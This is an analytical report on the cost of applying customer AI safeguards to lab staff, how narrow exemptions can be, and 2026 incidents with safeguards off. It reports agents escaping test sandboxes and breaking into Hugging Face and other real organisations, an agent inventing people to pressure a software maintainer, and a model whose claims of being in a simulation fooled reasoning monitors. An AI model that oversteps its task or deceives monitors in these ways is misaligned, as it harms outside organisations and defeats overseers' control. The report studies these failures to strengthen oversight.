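If blocked tasks used to take a fraction *d* of staff time and now take *s* times as long, they take *d* × *s* of the original total. The other work still takes 1 − *d*, so the new total is 1 + *d*(*s* − 1). If *d* is 2% and *s* is four, the same work takes 6% more time, or staff get 5.7% less done in the same hours.

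A small *d* can be misleading because it measures the time a task takes after AI has sped it up. In this example, doing the blocked tasks by hand would have taken about 8% of the original working time.

The 2% could arise if 5% of a lab's staff worked on subjects such as biology and computer security, and filters blocked tasks that filled 40% of their time. For those people, *d* would be 40%, and losing a fourfold speed-up on the blocked tasks would make their work take 2.2 times as long. They would get less than half as much done, although the lab as a whole would lose under 6% of its output.

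This is the loss if the researchers have to work without any AI. Often they could use a weaker model, as customers do when a classifier redirects their request to one. If the best model makes a task four times faster than working by hand and the weaker one makes it three times faster, a blocked task takes only a third longer than it would with the best model. With *d* at 2%, the extra time falls from 6% to 0.7%.

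Researchers can also drop a blocked task if it wasn't very important. Someone who can no longer make a dashboard quickly will probably go without one, and lose only what it was worth. But researchers can't drop a safety test that has to happen before a launch. If they are studying how the model behaves without its safeguards, they can't do the work by hand either, so the formula would greatly understate their loss.

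### Waiting for access

Staff who apply for a less restricted model may have to wait for an answer. If a researcher waits two of the roughly 21 working days in each month, the wait covers nearly a tenth of that person's working time. If 5% of staff wait this long, their waits cover about 0.5% of the lab's working time.

The lab loses all of that time only if the people waiting have nothing else to do. Some developers in METR's second trial said they often worked on an unrelated task while their agent ran. A researcher waiting for access on one project can likewise work on another. The lab then loses the time it takes to switch, plus anything lost by doing the work in a worse order.

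A delay wastes much more time when other people need the result. If 5% of a lab's 1,000 researchers each wait two days a month, those 50 people wait 100 days in total. If 45 of them have other useful work and lose nothing, the direct loss is ten days. But if each of the other five is holding up a team of ten, including themselves, the teams lose 100 days, which brings the loss back to 0.5% of the lab's working time. A manager can therefore reduce the loss by finding out which requests are holding up a team and answering those first.

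Some delays affect all staff at once. Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview from widespread internal use for a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first time the company had done so. Staff could still use older models. If the new one made them 10% more productive, a day's delay would lose each of them the equivalent of a tenth of a day's work.

A lab would lose much more by keeping each model from staff until the customer version was ready. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it. With the same 10% gain, giving up those six weeks would lose about 0.6 weeks of work, or 1.2% of a year. Three such models in a year would bring the loss to about 3.5%. This could exceed the loss from the filters, so a lab applying customer safeguards to staff could limit its losses by letting them start using each model under temporary controls.

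### Accidents that safeguards prevent

Safeguards also save some time by preventing accidents. Suppose that once a month an agent in a lab of 1,000 researchers deletes running experiments and destroys two days of work for each of 20 people. The lab loses 40 of its 21,000 person-days that month, or about 0.2%. A safeguard that prevented half of these accidents would save about 0.1% of the lab's working time.

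The frequency and size of the accidents are invented, but Anthropic has reported mass deletions of jobs on its clusters. A classifier that checks an agent's actions could stop such a deletion. A lab that already uses something like auto mode would prevent little further loss by adding the customers' subject filters, because a filter on biology questions wouldn't catch a deletion.

Preventing a large incident could save more. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted 20 to 25 days in total. If a safeguard reduced the yearly chance of pauses that long by ten percentage points, it would save an average of 2 to 2.5 days of training a year, or about 0.6%. But applying customer filters to everyday staff work might not reduce that chance. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests that the company ran without its usual classifiers, and the company would probably still need to run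 tests without them to learn how well its models can hack.

### Low, middle and high cases

The table below combines these losses for a lab that keeps its existing logging and monitoring, applies its customer-facing filters to all staff, and requires staff to request access to less restricted models. The estimates are based on 200 actions per person per day, five minutes to recover from each false block, and two days of waiting a month for those who need access. They exclude the wider delay to new models.

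| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 0.05% | 0.4% | 1.74% |
| Share of working time on blocked tasks (*d*) | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |
| How many times longer those tasks take (*s*) | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of staff who wait for access | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of waiting time that the lab loses | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Extra time from false blocks | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Extra time from blocked tasks | 0.04% | 2% | 15% |
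| Extra time from waiting | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Time saved by preventing accidents | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Total extra time** | **Under 0.1%** | **3%** | **19.5%** |

Anthropic measured the false-block rates, each on a different system. The values of *s* come from the 18% time saving in METR's trial, the top of the range for value in METR's survey, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The shares of staff, waiting time and blocked work are guesses.

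The inputs are unlikely to all be at their highest at once. If a filter blocked 5% of the lab's work, many people would switch to a weaker model rather than work without AI, so *s* would usually be well below four. The high case, a 16% fall in what staff get done in the same hours, is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

The table also leaves out the restriction on frontier AI development that Fable 5 had at launch. If that restriction applied to half of all staff time and the weaker model made each affected task take a third longer, the restriction alone would add about 17% to the lab's working time. If staff instead lost a fourfold speed-up on that work, the lab's total work would take two and a half times as long. Whether a lab includes this filter affects the estimate more than anything else.

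### Which input matters most

The next table shows where better data would help. Each row sets one input to its low and high values and keeps the others at their middle values, except that the two inputs about waiting change together.

| Input changed | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| How many times longer blocked tasks take (*s*) | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Share of working time on blocked tasks (*d*) | 1.2% | 6.0% |
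| False-block rate | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Waiting for access | 2.8% | 3.7% |

The help lost on blocked tasks has the widest range, followed closely by the share of work that is blocked. The total loss depends on the product of the two, so setting both to their high values raises it to 16%, far more than setting only one of them high.

A lab has more control over *d* than over *s*. It could run its filters on staff requests without enforcing them, see which tasks they would block, and then change the rules for those tasks. In the middle case, unblocking all of them would reduce the total loss from 3% to about 1%.

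Measuring *s* is harder, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI. A lab could randomly assign some of the affected tasks to the filtered model, then compare them with the rest on how long they took and how useful the results were. The experiment would need to include the tasks that staff least want to do without the best model, or it would have the same problem as METR's second trial.

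### From staff time to research progress

The rough conversion from Anthropic's April figures also applies to slowdowns. If the same work takes 3% more staff time, progress slows by about 0.6%, or two days a year. In the high case, it slows by a little over 3%, or about 12 days a year. Both delays are shorter than OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, although the comparison is loose because researchers could do other work during the pauses.

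The filters' computing power could matter about as much as the staff time they waste. Anthropic's best weapons classifiers seem to add a little over 0.8% to the computing needed to run a model. If a lab uses half its computing power to run models for staff, the filters take about 0.4% of the total. If progress falls in proportion, the lab loses 0.4% of its progress, compared with 0.6% from lost staff time. Filters that cover more subjects may need more computing power.

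Staff time could become less important as models do more of the research. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects available computing power to determine the pace of research almost entirely if models can fully improve themselves, with people mainly overseeing and checking the work. A false block that wasted five minutes of a researcher's day would then hardly matter, but a rule that made every agent wait for a person could cause a large loss by leaving expensive chips idle.

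The conversion also assumes that the lost time is spread across the lab, which is unlikely with filters on biology and hacking. If a security team has to approve a training run and a filter delays the team's tests by two days, the run starts two days late, even if the team is small.

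## Which work needs exemptions, and how narrow can they be?

A lab can't do some of its safety and security work with every customer safeguard on, so it has to exempt some of its staff. The exemptions can be narrow, because most of this work needs a model that doesn't refuse, or a blocking classifier switched off, but can still be done with logs, sandboxes and monitoring in place. The arguments for exempting everyone are much weaker, mainly because the filters would slow most employees down so little.

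### What has to be off, and what can stay on

Four kinds of work have a strong claim to an exemption, because the customer safeguards would spoil the results or prevent the work altogether.

| Work | What has to be off | What can usually stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a model's dangerous abilities | Refusals, and blocking classifiers for the subject of the test | Sandbox without internet access, logs, monitoring for escape attempts |
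| Training and testing classifiers | Refusals and blocking for the model that writes the dangerous examples | Logs, limits on who reads the answers |
| Studying deliberately misaligned models | Safety training against the behaviour under study, and any blocking of it | Isolation, simulated tools, logs, monitoring |
| Defensive security | Some blocking classifiers, and refusals too for advanced work | Logs, strong account security, limits on targets |

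When a lab tests how much a model could help an attacker, refusals hide what the model can do. Someone might later steal the model or get around its safeguards, and could then use those hidden abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted defenders, answered 95%. A tester with only the ordinary model might have concluded that it was almost harmless.

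The filters against hacking have to be off for such tests too, but a lab can keep other controls. In the summer, Anthropic added a classifier for escape attempts that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to use a sandbox with no internet access by default, to check it before every evaluation, and to have the model try to break out under close supervision before the tests begin. It says it follows the same rules itself. Some tests need the internet, and for those Anthropic first wants to find out whether testers can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its task.

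A lab can also leave a safeguard running without letting it block anything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when a hacking task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The safeguards only monitored the runs, so OpenAI could see what each model would do without their intervention.

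People who train classifiers need a helpful-only model that will write dangerous examples. To test the finished classifier, they leave it on and attack it. In either case, few people need to read the dangerous answers. In October, Anthropic reported on an automated system that attacks its biological weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. A lab could exempt a system like this and show most of the team only the scores.

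Research on misaligned models needs a model that behaves badly. When Anthropic tested a misaligned model that it had trained on exploitable environments, another model simulated the result of every action, so the misaligned model never attacked a real system. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. A classifier that blocked this text would have hidden the finding, but one that only labelled it could have recorded the finding and kept the details from researchers who didn't need them.

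Isolation is especially important for this research because monitoring may fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

### How far security teams need to go

Defensive security covers tasks with very different risks. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a defender asks for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines. With the lighter filters that vetted defenders get, it writes the program and a vulnerable practice server to test it on. If the defender then asks to run the attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even with the lighter filters, and only the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead.

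OpenAI says GPT-5.5 with the lighter filters can handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work, so much of a lab's security team could manage with a small exemption. The few who attack the lab's own live systems to find weaknesses would need a larger one.

Exempting a lab's security team from the classifiers alone may barely help it with advanced work. Vetted defenders in one of OpenAI's programmes can use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level filters against hacking. In OpenAI's tests, that version answered 2% of the advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version, so nearly all the refusals must have come from the model's own training.

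Staff who design drugs or proteins have a weaker claim to an exemption, because they can often keep working with a less capable model, and delays to their work don't leave the lab unaware of a danger. Exempting them may still make sense, since there are few of them and each could lose a lot of time.

Fable 5 launched with a restriction on frontier AI development. The reasons for that restriction don't apply to a lab's own employees, so the lab can leave it off for all of them.

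### Are employees safe enough to exempt?

A lab knows its employees and can discipline them, so it can reasonably skip the identity checks that customers face. But this doesn't help if an attacker takes over an employee's account, or if an agent does something harmful while working for an honest person.

A company also can't hold people accountable for actions it never sees. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Until it does, accountability is a weak reason to exempt unmonitored employees from the safeguards.

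Anthropic's requirements for customers could serve as a minimum standard for staff. A company that wants Anthropic to relax safeguards for its penetration testers must first confirm that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and uses phishing-resistant log-ins. Anthropic also normally keeps records of what these customers do. It would be hard to justify asking less of employees, some of whom can also access the lab's code and training systems.

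Each additional exempt employee also adds an account worth stealing. In 2025, Anthropic hired firms to watch for leaked access keys, especially for markets selling keys from exempt organisations. It listed the abuse of exemptions as one way an attacker might get help with weapons, though it considered this unlikely.

### Would a careful lab fall behind?

Labs also argue that if they slow themselves down, less careful rivals will take the lead. Stix and colleagues explain that even a small lead might matter, because once AI does much of the research, the company with the best models can improve them fastest and its lead keeps growing. A careful lab that fell behind would also lose influence over how the rest of the industry behaves.

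This is a serious argument against long pauses, but the filters delay progress too little for it to justify a general exemption. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, the delay is about two days a year. Zvi quotes Anthropic's description of runaway progress, in which automated research has the effect of scaling AI up between a thousandfold and ten-billion-fold within a year. If AI improved at a steady rate, a lab running two days late would be about 4% behind at the low end of that range and about 12% behind at the high end.

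In the high case, the delay is about 12 days, which would leave the lab about 20% behind at the thousandfold rate and more than 50% behind at the ten-billion-fold rate. But most of that delay comes from tasks the filters block completely, so the lab could avoid most of it by exempting the people who do those tasks.

Labs have already accepted longer delays for safety. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run while it secured the training environment, and restarted it only on 28 August. It still released Astra on 3 September, but the run was for future versions of the model, so the release doesn't prove the delay was harmless.

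When a leading lab saves time through exemptions, the rivals it is trying to beat also get some of the benefit. Zvi reports that Anthropic thinks it speeds up other developers in several ways: they train on its models' answers, use Claude in their own work and pick up its research, while its success attracts investment to the field. Zvi adds that companies push harder when they are behind. OpenAI similarly predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long.

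The case for exempting defenders is stronger if attackers will soon have comparable models, because a security team then has limited time to find and fix flaws first. Waiting several weeks for access could use up much of that time.

### What if slower progress is a good thing?

For people who think AI is advancing too fast, some of the lost research time is a benefit. Zvi argues that automated research could do harm just by moving faster than the world can adapt, even if the models stay under control. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that "Speed itself could become an important risk factor". By 15 January 2027, it plans either to publish options for governments to deal with the pace of AI development or to explain why it decided not to.

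Customer filters would be a poor way to slow the development of new capabilities, though, because they obstruct security and biosecurity staff far more than the people who train larger models. A lab with that goal could instead delay a training run or give it less computing power, without obstructing its safety researchers.

Anthropic uses "pacing" to mean both decisions a lab can make by itself and processes that require governments and industry to coordinate. The decisions put safety before speed when the two conflict, and the processes prevent a race to the bottom across the field. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism for pacing the field as soon as possible.

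One company can easily decide on its own to keep a filter on for most staff, because it loses so little by doing so. Halting large training runs for months is much harder without some assurance that rivals will do the same. So although a lab can reasonably cite the need for coordination when it declines to stop development, that need is a poor excuse for switching off such a filter.

Anthropic has put safety before speed in some decisions, such as its security push in April. But it was not slowing development broadly in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One goal in its roadmap is to avoid slowing AI development in democracies relative to autocracies. Zvi notes that Anthropic can't be objective when it concludes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit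 test. A lab deciding how much its own safeguards may slow it down has the same problem, which is a reason to let someone outside the research teams decide.

### Does friction hold back safety research?

The most convincing of the broader arguments is that safeguards slow safety research too. A filter could make a lab less safe if it slowed the people who look for dangers more than the people who add new abilities. It is likely to slow safety researchers more, because they ask many more questions about weapons, hacking and sabotage.

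But a lab can solve the problem by exempting only those researchers. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 staff, a ten-person biosecurity team accounted for 86% of the time lost to false blocks. Exempting those ten people would recover most of that time and keep the filter on for the other 99% of staff.

Labs can also favour safety research without relaxing any protection, as OpenAI did in August when it moved that research into its new secure environments first.

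Many projects serve two purposes, which makes exemptions harder to judge. A better test of hacking ability can also be a good training exercise, so a team has some reason to present its work as safety research. The person who approves exemptions should therefore ask which requests the safeguards block and why the ordinary model won't do, because the answers are much better evidence of need than the team's name.

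### How labs exempt people outside the company

Labs' programmes for outside experts give some idea of how quickly a lab could approve its own staff. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels.

| Level | Typical work | Approved users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
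| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants who qualify for a lower level get it while they wait for a decision on a higher one. The usage policy still applies in full, and Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Customers generally have to let Anthropic keep their data, although some organisations that are already exempt from data retention can use the programme without doing so.

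Some decisions come much faster than the targets. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher one morning and that the company approved the researcher's application within three hours. This is one anecdote from an earlier version of the programme, and the applicant's case may have been unusually easy to check. In an earlier version of its help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and warned that approved users might still run into blocks.

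It is mostly unknown how many people have wider access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Neither company appears to have published how many individuals have an exemption.

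Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will prevent some legitimate work on fixing weaknesses. A lab would have less excuse for making its own security team wait, since it can ask their manager what they are working on.

Biologists have similar programmes, but fewer details have been published. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI says there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers. In September it also opened a specialised model for biology and drug discovery to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic was still promising a route for professional biologists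 in August. Neither company appears to have published waiting times or numbers of approved users for biology.

If a lab matched Anthropic's two-day target and let approvals last a year, waiting would hardly affect its productivity. The middle case of the earlier estimate assumed that 5% of staff wait two days every month, which adds about 0.2% to the lab's working time. If they waited two days once a year instead, that would add about 0.02%.

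### Designs for a lab's own staff

Stix and colleagues recommend that labs write an internal usage policy with levels of access based on necessity and possibly security clearance. This recommendation leaves open how people get access and how long they keep it. There are four main designs, and a lab could combine them.

A few labs say they already offer time-limited access to helpful-only models on application, which ensures that forgotten permissions expire. But if each permission lasts a month, a researcher on a six-month project has to apply six times. A lab can reduce this burden by letting the permission last as long as the project and replacing only the log-in details more often. Anthropic does something similar with customers. Their access keys for its lowest level of security exemption currently expire within seven days, but the approval lasts longer.

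Access by team means the least waiting, and it suits biosecurity and security teams because many of their requests would trigger the filters. Its main weakness is that the list tends to grow, as new people join and those who move to other work keep their access. For customers, Anthropic limits this with a cap of 75 or 25 users, which includes every administrator. If a customer exceeds the cap, all its exempt workspaces lose access until the number falls. A lab could instead refuse to add anyone to a full list until somebody leaves, because cutting off everyone's access would be too disruptive during an emergency.

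Exemption needs also vary within teams. Anthropic advises customers to give the highest level of exemption only to the small group whose work is still blocked at the level below, and to give none to employees who don't do security work. A lab's security engineers could likewise use lighter filters for everyday work and a model without refusals only for authorised attacks.

Keeping the safeguards on by default and approving requests quickly makes more sense for people who need an exemption only occasionally. An engineer investigating a break-in at night can't wait two days, so a lab could grant emergency access at once and review it the next morning. Approval should cover a whole task, because a manager who had to approve every blocked request would soon develop approval fatigue, as users of coding agents do. The manager also needs time to read each application, and will have more of it if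 the filters rarely block ordinary work.

Isolated environments are best for helpful-only and deliberately misaligned models. They can stop an agent from reaching the internet or the lab's main systems, and a lab can use them to test a new model before it knows how the model behaves. Zvi reports that Anthropic began with a limited deployment of Model 2 in places with better controls. But researchers may have to move data and tools in and out of these environments, so it would be wasteful to put every exempt person there. A security engineer examining malware, for example, may need only a filter switched off.

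Isolating a computer doesn't stop a researcher from remembering an answer about a pathogen and misusing it later. For dangerous knowledge, a lab has to limit who can ask and keep a record of the answers. It should therefore have separate switches for blocking and logging, unlike the internal-use flag at Anthropic that turned off both.

The people who grant exemptions shouldn't be the ones who need the results of the exempted work. Stix and colleagues recommend an internal board and an internal team to supervise internal deployment and enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. If the board had to decide every application, it could cause the same delays as the committees that approve changes at software companies. It would do better to set the rules and regularly check who has an exemption, while a named member of the team approves routine requests the same day.

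## What has gone wrong with safeguards off, and who could abuse an exemption?

In the most serious incidents at AI labs in 2026, companies or government testers had switched off customer safeguards to measure how well models could hack. The models broke into several real organisations, though investigators have found little lasting harm. Customer safeguards would probably have stopped most of the attacks, as would properly sealed test environments. There is less evidence about misuse by people. Anthropic accidentally exempted about 50,000 contractors from its biological weapons filters for eleven months. It later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it wasn't checking for misuse at the time.

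### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never planned to release, could exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed afterwards that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", because they would have hidden what the models could do. It had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests and reduced the models' own refusals. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that customers' coding agents get.

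OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet, but they broke out and went looking for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used log-in details they had found online to get into accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

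OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams noticed agents passing messages through a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders took the store offline, fixed the flaws they knew about, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

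OpenAI later checked what its customer safeguards would have done, and found that the classifiers would have flagged the models' work as unsafe. With the software and standing instructions that customers' coding agents use, models attacked systems outside the test less than 1% as often as they did in the research set-up. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran the checks.

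The result for the classifiers is of limited use because OpenAI had asked the models to hack. The classifiers would have flagged the permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones, making the test worthless. The instructions and the automatic reviewer are more promising because they could let a model attack its assigned target while keeping it away from other systems. OpenAI would have to check that cautious instructions didn't also make the model try less hard.

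Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in, although staff had already received an alert in June and let the test run. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It now expects the staff it pages to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

Some of the pressure on the models came from the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Removing impossible tasks would have taken some staff time but wouldn't have slowed anyone's daily work.

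### Anthropic's hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that Claude models had also attacked real systems. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off, as OpenAI's had been. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

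| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real |
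| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. A lab that runs tests on this scale can't rely on such behaviour being rare.

Anthropic tested several safeguards on records of the first three incidents. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three. Auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run, would have blocked two. New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this claim as true. Auto mode avoids this weakness because its classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations.

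The ordinary hacking classifiers would have spoiled this measurement too, but checks for actions outside the exercise could have stayed on. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic also took a long time to notice the incidents. The earliest was in January, and the company began looking only in July. Until then it had usually reviewed just a sample of test transcripts after the runs ended. Zvi takes this as a reason to doubt the company's assurances that its monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. The first search also missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could confirm that the first three incidents were the only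 ones. Anthropic then searched far more widely and found no others as severe. METR is investigating independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

Newer models behave better, but other protections are still necessary. In a simulated version of one of these tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

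### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July, although nothing in its test environment broke. It tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

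AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in what works out to nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

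A far higher proportion of runs went wrong than in Anthropic's tests. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

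AISI doesn't appear to have published a test of whether customer classifiers would have stopped all this. The classifiers would probably have blocked the malicious code, since Anthropic's released models have filters against writing malware. It's less clear whether they would have caught the fake identities, because a message urging someone to approve a change can look ordinary. A check on the agent's actions might have caught them if it had been given the information that the exercise didn't include real people.

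AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. It stopped the runs within an hour of its security team's alert, though the behaviour had started three days earlier. It acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided, and that in several cases this had depended on people being vigilant.

### How much do these incidents count against exemptions?

These incidents seem, broadly, to have done little lasting harm, which supporters of exemptions can cite in reply to critics. But code was stolen, records were deleted, and Hugging Face had to respond to a serious attack. The limited harm was also partly luck. The internal research model at Anthropic stopped when it identified its target as real, but when the company reran the incident from various points, the model usually carried on.

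A better reply is that several of these incidents were failures of containment. Scientific American reports that Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment. Anthropic's partner left a connection open by mistake, Meta disclosed a similar error, and AISI opened one deliberately. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

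This is right, but it doesn't show that turning off the classifiers was harmless. The attacks needed both an open route to the internet and a model with nothing to block it. A lab that removes one protection depends more on the others, and all three organisations found their remaining protections weaker than they had assumed. For tests that need the classifiers off, the sensible response is to spend more on isolation and live monitoring, as the labs have done.

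These cases are much weaker evidence about everyday staff use. None began with an employee misusing a model. In each, somebody had instructed a model to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely without such an instruction. An engineer who uses Claude to tidy up training code is in a very different situation, but a security engineer who gives an unfiltered agent a hacking task and an internet connection is in almost the same one. Engineers who do that kind of security work are also among the staff most likely to need an exemption.

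### The contractors whose filters were off

Anthropic pays people through outside firms to talk to its models and rate their answers, and it uses the results in training. It first released models with classifiers that block biological weapons content in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web reported this from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

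Roughly 50,000 contractors had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Nobody had decided to exempt them; they got the access through a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent conversations to reviewers.

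Anthropic left the vetting of these people to the firms, many of which had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of would-be weapons maker that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the firms, for instance in red-teaming, where people try to draw harmful answers out of a model.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Anthropic could do this only because the raw transcripts still existed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff then read some of them.

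| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

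This is fairly good evidence that contractors didn't misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence that none of them did. The review could only find what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful. The sample of red-teaming transcripts was also small. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a one-in-20 chance of including none of them. The small sample matters because a red-teaming job would have been the best cover for misuse. Zvi also doubts that short conversations are safe, since a person stuck on one step of making a weapon may need only one answer.

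The largest group in the table is the most relevant to staff exemptions, and it seems to have had the least scrutiny. Most of those 757 transcripts were presumably legitimate, because some of Anthropic's staff have to ask about weapons as part of their testing. But a review that assumes legitimacy can't provide evidence that employees are safe to exempt.

### What the filters would have cost the contractors

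Leaving the classifiers on would have closed the gap and hardly slowed the work. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over eleven months. Anthropic's best weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of customers' requests, and at that rate each contractor would have been blocked once or twice. An early 2025 version flagged 0.38%, which would have meant about ten blocks each. Only the red-teamers would have needed an exemption, and Anthropic could have given them one while leaving the logging on.

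When a very small share of people might be dangerous, the chance of exempting one depends heavily on how many people are exempt. As an invented example, suppose that one in 100,000 people with unfiltered access would use it to seek a weapon. The chance of at least one such person is 39% in a group of 50,000 and 0.05% in a group of 50. The true rates are unknown, and a dangerous person might apply for the job to get access, but a smaller group is also easier to vet.

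The contractor platforms had a second problem, and this time people misused their access. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly, and had been using models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

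Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no model weights or customer data. Zvi thinks they are unlikely to have been working on weapons and worries more that they were collecting the model's answers to train another model. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found it only because of a tip.

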